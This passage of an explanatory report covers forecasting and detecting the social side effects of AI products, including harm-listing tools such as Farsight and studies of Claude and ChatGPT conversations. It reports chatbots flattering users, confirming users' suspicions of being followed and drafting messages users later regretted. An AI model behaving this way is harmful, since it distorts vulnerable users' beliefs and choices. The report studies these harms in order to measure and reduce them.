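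The lack of variation is a serious weakness for finding side effects, because the harm often falls on a few unusual people. Suppose that 95 out of 100 teenagers use the companion app for half an hour a day and the other five use it for six hours, for an average of about 47 minutes. A simulation in which everybody uses the app for 47 minutes would get the average right but miss the five teenagers the company should worry about.

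Models do better at predicting how a change affects a whole group. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the designs of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were just as good for unpublished studies that it could not have seen in training. A developer could use such predictions to compare several warnings about heavy AI use before testing the best ones on real people. But survey experiments usually measure people's answers minutes after they read something, so they can miss harms that develop slowly and go unreported, such as a user losing friends over a year.

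### Why side effects are harder to forecast

Tournament organisers choose questions they will be able to settle. One Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, a number the company publishes. No one publishes a count of the friendships that AI companions have ended, but a forecaster can use a substitute, such as the share of teenagers who report feeling lonely in a survey. However, loneliness may rise for other reasons, and some isolated users will say they feel fine.

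New products also have few precedents. To estimate how many users will become dependent on an AI companion, a forecaster might start from rates of dependence on television, social media or gambling, and the choice could easily change the answer tenfold. There is usually no market price to use either. If today's systems get part of their accuracy from market prices, as Good Judgment suspects, they will do worse on questions without one.

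Skill at long-term forecasting is hard to measure because the results take years to arrive. All the questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months, but a forecast about teenagers' friendships in 2031 can't be scored until then, when the model that made it will be long obsolete. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. AI forecasters could be better or worse than humans at these questions, and short tournaments can't show which.

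Forecasters don't consider a harm unless someone asks about it. In 2026, a developer at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested whether AI could also come up with the questions. The aim was a public service in which AI agents would divide up research on important questions and store their findings for reuse. This would be a large version of the forecasting tools that Forethought wants people to build early.

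The developer began with twelve broad questions about AI, such as whether it would lead to an extreme concentration of power and wealth. Models broke these into narrower questions, and then into ones that people could eventually settle. For example, they turned a broad question about AI propaganda into one about whether a leading journal would, by 2029, publish a study showing that interactive AI changes political beliefs more durably than ordinary media. The developer picked 36 of the resulting questions, had an AI agent split each into ten research tasks, and ran the research and forecasts for five of them.

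The developer gave the models 9 out of 10 for identifying important questions, 7 for research, and 6.5 for both finding measurable substitutes and forecasting. These scores are one person's impressions, and none of the forecasts had come due. Models often chose dates too early for anything interesting to happen. On one question, an agent gave too much weight to a government review of about 3,000 records that had found no example of the problem. A forecaster could make the same mistake about the companion app by treating a lack of complaints as evidence that users are well.

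To prevent side effects, a company also needs to forecast what would happen if it changed the product. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but still trailed superforecasters.

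Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose apps with a break reminder have more dependent users than apps without one. The reminders may be useless, or worried companies may have added them because their users were already dependent. A company wants to know what the reminder itself does, which is a causal question. Alexander suggests asking an AI for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the reminder. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people but manageable for AI. The method works only if the list includes the circumstances that matter.

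Nobody can replay history to check such an answer, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and observe the result. This can show whether AI confuses cause with coincidence. To test whether AI can predict how lonely teenagers will respond, the company would still have to give the reminder to a random half of its users.

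### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that a new feature will make many users dependent. The company drops the feature in response, and no users become dependent. The warning worked, yet it gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. If developers trained the system on such scores, it would learn to give weaker warnings to the companies that act on them.

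Developers can avoid penalizing useful warnings by scoring only conditional forecasts, such as the chance of harm if the company launches the feature unchanged. If the company drops the feature, the forecast gets no score. This leaves a biased record, because people can check only the forecasts they ignored. A company could correct for the bias by launching some doubtful features in a small trial anyway, but that would be unethical for serious harms.

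Forecasts can also help cause what they predict. If a respected system forecasts that most teenagers will have an AI companion by 2028, investors may fund more of them and parents may stop resisting them. The interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* covers self-fulfilling prophecy in relation to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which competition between the United States and China helps bring about disaster. A government that believed the scenario could decide it had to race, or it could start negotiating to prevent the disaster. Forecasters have some influence over the response, because they can report what would make a bad outcome less likely as well as how likely it is.

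### The record on AI's own social effects

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI and its effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Kokotajlo had expected a great surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into ideological camps. By his own account, propaganda grew less than he had feared and he was probably wrong about persuasion.

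According to Nardo, the difference arises because technical progress has followed fairly steady trends that forecasters can extend, while they have no such trend for how voters will react to job losses. This fits Lazar's complaint that people predict social outcomes from the technology alone and forget the institutions that respond to it. But one scenario by one author is weak evidence, and warnings about propaganda may have prompted some of the efforts that limited it.

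Forecasts of AI's capabilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one by the end of the year.

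Predictions about the economy were closer. Forecasters typically expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd adds that most of them correctly expected no large effect on total employment by late 2026. Knowing a field well does not guarantee better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well.

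These mistakes could partly cancel out or make each other worse. A forecaster who underestimates how persuasive next year's AI companion will be, but overestimates how easily people become attached, might get the right answer by luck. If AI capabilities keep arriving earlier than forecast, the harms that depend on them may too, and a company that waits for a confident forecast could act too late. None of the predictions Nardo reviews is about emotional dependence on chatbots, although the 2021 scenario correctly predicted chatbots that talk about their feelings.

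## Farsight and other tools that list possible harms before release

An AI forecaster can estimate the chance of a harm only after someone has thought of it. To help with that first step, several research groups have built tools that list possible harms while a product is still easy to change. An early example is Farsight, which researchers built at Google for people who create applications by writing prompts, or instructions, for a language model.

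### How Farsight works

Farsight runs inside the software where a developer writes and tests prompts (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). It converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares that list with the lists for more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about AI failures and harms. A symbol on the screen shows how many reports resemble the prompt.

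The researchers set the threshold for a warning using 1,000 prompts from real developers, about 30% of which matched past news closely enough to trigger the strongest alert. A strong alert therefore means that a prompt resembles past news more than most prompts do, which is only a rough guide to danger. A product with a new kind of side effect might trigger no alert because no journalist has written about that side effect yet.

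Clicking the symbol opens a list of related articles and possible uses of the application. A language model has sorted the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse. Another click opens a tree diagram. The model generates six uses, then five groups of people each use might affect, then one harm for each group, which makes 30 harms. Two of the five groups are affected only indirectly. The developer can edit, delete or add anything, rate how severe a harm is, and have the model generate new branches from the changes.

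### Two studies at Google

While designing Farsight, the researchers showed early versions to 10 Google employees. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI products, and did not usually think about harms when writing prompts. Participants liked being able to edit the AI's suggestions, but had little interest in a cartoon-style assistant or a feed of the latest incidents.

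The main study had 42 participants, also from Google. They first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. Then they listed harms from a filter that detects toxic comments, using one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version without the tree, or a document that combined Microsoft's guide to finding harms with an academic list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

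After using Farsight, people working unaided found an average of 2.4 more harms than on their first unaided attempt. The gain was 3.0 with the simpler version, so the tree was not clearly necessary. The document made almost no difference. In a separate comparison, participants reported about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the document, but this result is less impressive because the AI had written many of those harms and participants only had to select them.

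Participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started from ways the feature could fail, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use it and why. Farsight users in particular began to consider harms that occur even when the feature works, which is necessary for finding societal side effects. One such harm is students using a summariser to avoid reading.

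Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of each harm without knowing which tool had produced it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the tools, so the additional harms did not appear to be more important. But the raters barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one rater gave the lowest likelihood score to the harm that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and another gave it the highest.

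### A homework helper

Some participants also tried Farsight on a prompt for a maths tutor, which told the model to act as a great maths teacher and explain ideas in simple terms. The related news Farsight showed included general articles about chatbots making things up, which some participants thought had little to do with maths.

Participants recorded more specific harms in the tree, some written by the AI and some by themselves. For example, students might cheat, learn a wrong method, or miss out on teaching suited to their individual needs, and students without the app might fall behind those who had it. One participant saw teachers in the tree and added that they might struggle to fit the app into their lessons. The AI also suggested that scammers could use the tutor to explain complex investments to their victims, which some people found interesting and others unrealistic.

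Suppose the developer deletes the branch about scammers, keeps the one about cheating, and rewrites the prompt so that the app gives a hint before an answer. Some students will probably leave for an app that answers at once, but the tree doesn't estimate how many. It also can't show whether the hints help, which would take a randomised trial.

The tree could also easily miss a student who starts by telling the homework helper about a bad day at school and ends up using it as a companion. The developer could add "lonely students" to the tree, and the model would then list possible harms to them, but the developer would have to think of that group first.

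### Familiar harms and surprising ones

Language models tend to repeat what is common in their training data. In a sample list for the comment filter, moderators, social media users and advertisers may all feel "frustrated or anxious about the accuracy of the AI tool". The list does include one harm that a developer could easily overlook: customer service agents may lose the skill of recognising abusive customers themselves. Farsight used PaLM 2, an old Google model, and today's models would probably repeat themselves less.

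One remedy is to make the model search more widely. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life, because they expected that it would otherwise give only the best-known uses. The list covered 96% of the uses they had found in published research. Researchers had overlooked about 12% of the uses on the list, such as identifying illegal loggers.

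GPT-4 also sorted the uses by risk level under the European Union's AI Act, and compliance experts judged 94.5% of these labels correct. More than half of the uses were high-risk or prohibited. But developers who had not seen the labels thought most of the uses were only slightly risky for society. A tool that lists uses but leaves developers to judge the risks may therefore change little.

Many developers don't look for harms at all. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed that data scientists at a technology company mostly ignored its responsible AI templates. The researchers concluded that familiar headlines about biased algorithms no longer affected these data scientists, so they built an AI system that writes surprising stories about a developer's own product. It combines types of harm with affected people, discards stories that resemble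 many others, and picks the two most severe.

In one story, an AI schedules lift repairs according to how much people use each lift. The software works as its designers intended, but the accessible lift breaks down and traps the only employee who needs it. The researchers tested such stories with 29 practitioners, who looked for harms in their own projects. Those who read these stories spent about ten times as long searching as those who read ordinary AI-written stories, and found about five times as many new categories of harm.

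Picking stories for surprise and severity probably makes them less likely to come true. For a companion app, the system might pick a story about a spectacular scandal over one about thousands of users who each see their friends a little less often. Its stories were also slightly less relevant to the product than ordinary ones.

Other researchers have tried to help developers understand one harm in more depth. *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) describes a chatbot that guides developers through the point of view of people their software affects. In a study of 18 developers, based on a real case of online harassment of Muslim women, participants got better at restating the women's concerns over several attempts. This should help developers respond to a complaint, but foreseeing a harm that nobody has complained about is harder.

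### Adding likelihoods and remedies

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is meant to estimate how likely harms are and suggest how to prevent them, neither of which Farsight does. It ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product, comparing the wording and features such as the technology, setting and users. For a digital wallet, it picked a case in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations. A comparison of the wording alone picked a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train an AI.

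RiskLens then describes how something similar could happen with the new product, rates the risk's likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests remedies. The user can change the ratings. In a study with 21 people, participants rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 measures after using the tool. But the study had no control group, and no independent reviewers judged the plans. The researchers measured whether people found the risk ratings useful, not whether the ratings were accurate. Participants became more confident in their plans, which would be a problem if the ratings were wrong.

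A team could instead send its list to an AI forecaster, but someone would first have to turn a harm such as "students may feel left behind" into a question with a clear answer.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Participants in the Farsight study disagreed about that example. Some thought it was important to consider students who did not use the maths tutor, while others said an app could not harm people who didn't use it. The disagreement reflected different views of what a developer is responsible for. If a developer works alone with an AI, the developer's own views and the model's training largely determine which harms are listed.

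In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public how to address harms from AI in the media, such as unemployment and addiction. They used short stories about these harms, written by GPT-4 and set in the United States five years ahead. Forty people read some of the stories and suggested who should act and what they should do. The researchers condensed the answers into 228 proposals, and 86 other people rated them.

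Government was the party expected to act in 27% of the proposals, technology companies in 26% and news publishers in 21%. But only 10% of the highest-priority proposals called on government, compared with 18% for schools. People gave bans a low priority. For addiction, the suggestions often named schools and public health officials, whom a software developer might not think of.

The researchers still made many of the decisions. They chose the ten harms, replacing three that had ranked highly, including changes to people's jobs, with others that seemed easier to address through policy. They also left out suggestions that governments could not carry out, such as families stepping in when a relative was addicted to AI-generated content. The participants were not a representative sample. They agreed with most of the proposals, perhaps because agreeing had no consequences for them, so the method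 is better at finding people who could help than at choosing between them.

### Whether a list is enough

In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue that foreseeing harms is only one of four steps. A team should first plan who will take part, which effects to look for and how it will respond. It should then list possible harms, act on them and evaluate how well the whole process worked. If the team cannot reduce a risk enough, it should consider stopping the project.

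They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs offering a chatbot to veterans who are waiting for a mental health counsellor. Engineers might worry mainly about bad advice. A wider group that included veterans and social scientists might also foresee that some users would come to depend on the chatbot and drop out of human counselling, or that the department would use the chatbot's popularity to justify cutting in-person services. To prevent those cuts, someone in charge of the budget would have to promise to keep the counsellors, because no change to the chatbot's prompt could prevent them.

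Wang and colleagues illustrate Farsight with an easier case, an imaginary teacher who starts building an app to give feedback on essays. She reads the list of harms, decides they outweigh the convenience, and drops the project. She can do this because she is the app's developer, owner and main user. Engineers at a company often can't cancel a product after reading the list, which may never reach the managers who can.

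Katzman and colleagues would judge a team by how it looked for harms and what it did about them, because a forecast will turn out wrong if the team prevents the harm. They want regulators to hold developers liable for harm if the developers skipped steps or did them badly. Companies could respond by producing long lists of harms just for show, which AI makes very easy. Katzman and colleagues accept that some companies will comply only superficially, but point out that auditors could at least check the documents.

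None of these studies shows that a tool prevented harm to users. Nahar and colleagues planned the longest follow-up, a survey two months later asking participants whether they had changed anything in their projects. Even if many had, their answers would not show whether users were better off. Finding that out would require comparing products whose developers used the tool with similar products whose developers did not.

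The best argument for these tools is that they take little effort to use and that many developers would otherwise not think about harms at all. One Farsight user said of a far-fetched suggestion that "it is still kind of helpful to think beyond the immediate use case". After seeing the possible harms, several participants proposed remedies without being asked, such as letting people appeal when the comment filter removed their posts. One said they would reconsider whether to build the feature.

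Other participants found the lists discouraging. One felt anxious because there seemed to be little they could do, and another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", which a list without remedies might use up. The defence is still convincing for something like the homework helper, where one developer can read about cheating and change the prompt the same day. It is weaker for the companion app, whose makers earn money from their users' attachment.

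## Measuring harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Once people are using a product, its developer can look for early signs of harm in how they use it. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, describes one such search. Two Anthropic researchers worked with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. They used AI to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judge and act in ways that don't reflect their own values.

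### How Clio works

The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations without employees reading them. Claude first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted help with (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Clio compares these answers by meaning, as Farsight does, and groups similar ones. Claude then writes a title and a short description for each group, and researchers browse the groups on a map or in a hierarchy.

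Suppose 400 users of the companion app each mention cancelling a plan so they can stay in and chat with it. No single conversation would stand out, but Clio could group these conversations under "cancelling social plans". This could reveal the harm even if nobody had thought of it beforehand, which is an advantage over the tools that list harms before release.

To protect privacy, Claude leaves out personal details when it summarises conversations and describes groups of them. Clio drops any group with too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic tested this on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, questions how well tools like Clio protect users.

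Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested how well it sorts conversations by topic, using 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Anthropic has also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules when viewed alone. In safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. A company could use the same method to find users who are becoming dependent on a chatbot, but many of those users would probably object.

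Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour and cannot detect what happens outside the conversation. Both limits matter for studying side effects, because severe cases are rare and most of the damage happens in the user's life.

### What the researchers counted

Anthropic illustrates the three forms of disempowerment with a user who is having relationship trouble and asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If Claude says that protecting oneself matters more than talking things through, the user may adopt a priority that isn't their own. If Claude drafts an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, they may have acted in a way they would not have chosen.

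This definition leaves out several other side effects. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS does not count as disempowered. A companion app user who slowly loses touch with friends might not count either, if their beliefs are accurate and they act on their own values.

The researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, meaning that a conversation had features that made harm more likely. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where there is potential for harm even if the doctor behaves well, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient. They counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because this method misses anyone who regretted the message later and never told Claude.

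The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each form of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. The researchers then used Clio's method to group summaries of the conversations and see what was happening in them.

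To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven measures, which gave 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Within one level is an easy standard to meet, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The 50 conversations also came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers chose to include many that looked severe. This sample was reasonable for testing whether Opus 4.5 recognises severe cases, but it provides little evidence of how often Opus 4.5 raises false alarms in ordinary conversations. In a separate check, the small model had wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

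### How common the signs of harm were

The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential, so its rates can be higher than those in the severe column.

| What may be distorted | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
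| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in an acute crisis, and 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment to Claude. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of harm, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software, which made up about 40% of the total.

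Users' beliefs usually became distorted because Claude agreed too readily, and less often because it invented facts. In some conversations, users said they were being watched or followed, and Claude confirmed each new suspicion with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, people asked Claude what to text a romantic interest, sent its exact words and came back for the next message. Some regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most had repeatedly asked for this kind of help, and few had objected to what they got.

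If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The researchers consider 100 million a conservative figure, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. The number of people affected could be much lower than the number of conversations. If each affected user had ten such conversations a day, the 76,000 would involve only 7,600 people. The rates may differ considerably for other chatbots, and a companion app would probably have more attached users than Claude.

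### Why rare harms are hard to count

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations is affected, and that a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These error rates are hypothetical. Among 1.3 million conversations, the classifier would correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag about 1,299, so only about 43% of its flags would be right:

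1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,299) ≈ 0.43

A company that trusted every flag would estimate that about 1 in 570 conversations was affected, more than twice the true rate. The false alarms would do little damage if the companion app suggested that flagged users call a friend, but if it locked their accounts, more than half of the people it locked out would have been flagged by mistake.

Anthropic's screening step helps by removing most harmless conversations before Opus 4.5 can misjudge them, but small errors could still greatly affect the results. The reported rate of severe potential to distort beliefs comes to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave this rating to 1% of the conversations left after screening, it would produce about 1,100 false positives.

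To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless conversations, someone would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no false alarms. The human check covered 50 conversations. The researchers accept that their method does not give precise rates, so "1 in 1,300" is best read as a rough estimate.

Comparisons between topics are more reliable than the rates themselves, because errors would have to be far more common in some topics to create the gap between 8% and less than 1%. Error rates may differ somewhat, since a coding session contains little that a model could mistake for flattery about a user's partner, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

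### The rise during 2025 and what users liked

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

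Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People were also discussing risky topics more often, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started using it.

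The mix of people who give feedback may have changed as well. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are complaints about broken code and 40 (4%) show signs of disempowerment. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, those 40 become 6.7% of the remaining 600, although nobody is worse off. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the rise is weak evidence that Claude was becoming more harmful, though it is a good reason to keep measuring.

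Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it. But it was above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

This approval matters because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

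The researchers did not test a change to Claude, so they identified possible harm but did not prevent any. Anthropic says its safeguards mainly check single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying users across many conversations. It also warns that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users often willingly let Claude judge for them.

### What a controlled experiment added

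OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already followed individual users in 2025. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), researchers ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

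Even among these heavy users, most rarely showed any given sign. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden these few. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more of the signs, which suggests the classifiers were detecting something real.

But the conversations could also be misleading. Most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. Yet when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. Phang and colleagues think people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice.

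*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 28-day experiment in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

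For the same amount of use, people assigned to either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text. These advantages shrank with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. Although people were assigned at random, the voices led them to talk for longer, so adjusting for time spent could hide part of a voice's effect.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, and people who began with less social contact tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels, but other differences could still explain the result. Participants overall were slightly less lonely by the end and also socialised less. Because every participant used ChatGPT, we can't tell from this study whether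 it caused either change.

The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion app. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, both studies also excluded people who said they were under 18.

An experiment of this size is also too small to study rare harms. The participants had 31,857 conversations. If 1 in 1,300 of these had severe potential to distort beliefs, as with Claude, there would be about 25, or fewer than three for each of the nine combinations of voice and topic. A company needs its usage data to find enough of these conversations.

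### When a company studies its own product

Anthropic and OpenAI both had a commercial interest in what these studies found. A company can choose which harms to measure and which results to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check its data. In Anthropic's case, Claude also judged conversations with Claude. If its training had left it unable to recognize some kinds of flattery as harmful, it might flatter a user in one of those ways and then rate the conversation as harmless.

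Anthropic published the awkward finding that users preferred potentially disempowering conversations, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others could try them on other chatbots. This is some evidence against a cover-up, but it does not show what a less willing company would publish, or what Anthropic would do with a finding that threatened its income.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, designed their own studies of Claude's users. Each team used Clio, which Anthropic had renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams saw only group descriptions and totals.

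The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, risks to user privacy, confidential business information and information that could help people break Anthropic's rules. Otherwise the teams could publish what they liked, including results that embarrassed the company.

The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Users still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's work before using it. This is mildly reassuring about people's control over what they delegate, though their understanding of Claude's work varied.

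The Oxford team's early results showed that users were more positive when Claude was warm and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These patterns do not show whether Claude influenced users or users influenced Claude. METR's early results suggested that newer models save programmers more time. The Oxford and METR teams had not finished their reports when Anthropic announced the results, and none of the three teams had repeated the disempowerment study.

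Anthropic still controlled much of the process. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose teams it already knew, paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers. Its staff reviewed every group description and had the final say on what data to share. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly to hide how users had got around safeguards, and told the teams why. They also dropped all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading results. That decision may have been right, but the Oxford team could not check it against the conversations.

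Anthropic let outsiders test its privacy protections. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They did not succeed, though they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software.

The pilot also showed that a poorly worded question can easily lead Claude to report harm that did not occur. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", it will find a fault every time. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to overstate problems even without such a question, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using the size of the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

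The disempowerment researchers avoided the worst of this problem because their rates came from a separate rating step in which Opus 4.5 could answer "none". But they used the groups to work out how Claude distorted beliefs, so the finding that it did so mostly by agreeing too readily is less certain than the rates.

The outside teams could practise their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. A better check would be to ask Claude users to volunteer their conversations, as participants in the ChatGPT experiment did. Outside researchers could then read a few thousand of them and count Claude's mistakes. Volunteers may differ from other users, but this would give a much better estimate of the false alarm rate than 50 conversations can.

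## Reducing flattery in relationship advice: from detection to retraining

Three months after the disempowerment study, Anthropic reported an attempt to correct a narrower problem, sycophancy in personal advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how researchers measured the sycophancy, looked for its causes and used what they learned to train new models.

A user who describes a quarrel with their partner and asks who was right is using Claude as intended. A reply that takes the user's side is pleasant to read, but Claude has only one person's account. If it says the partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user (manipulating them into doubting their own memory), the user may end the relationship over a misunderstanding.

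### From a million conversations to a diagnosis

The researchers used Clio to sample 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. They kept only one conversation per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

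Another classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The researchers focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations (about 1,130, estimated from the percentages, or a third of the total).

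Claude often simply agreed that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

The researchers noticed that users challenged Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

The extra pushback cannot explain much by itself. If a challenge had the same effect on every topic, the higher frequency would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point:

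(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5

The rate of flattery in relationship conversations was 16 points above the overall rate. Pushback may affect Claude much more when the subject is a partner. Claude may also take the user's side before any pushback, because the first message already tells a one-sided story. Anthropic suspects that pushback and one-sided accounts work together, so a model trained only to withstand pushback could still flatter users who never push back.

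### Training on invented quarrels

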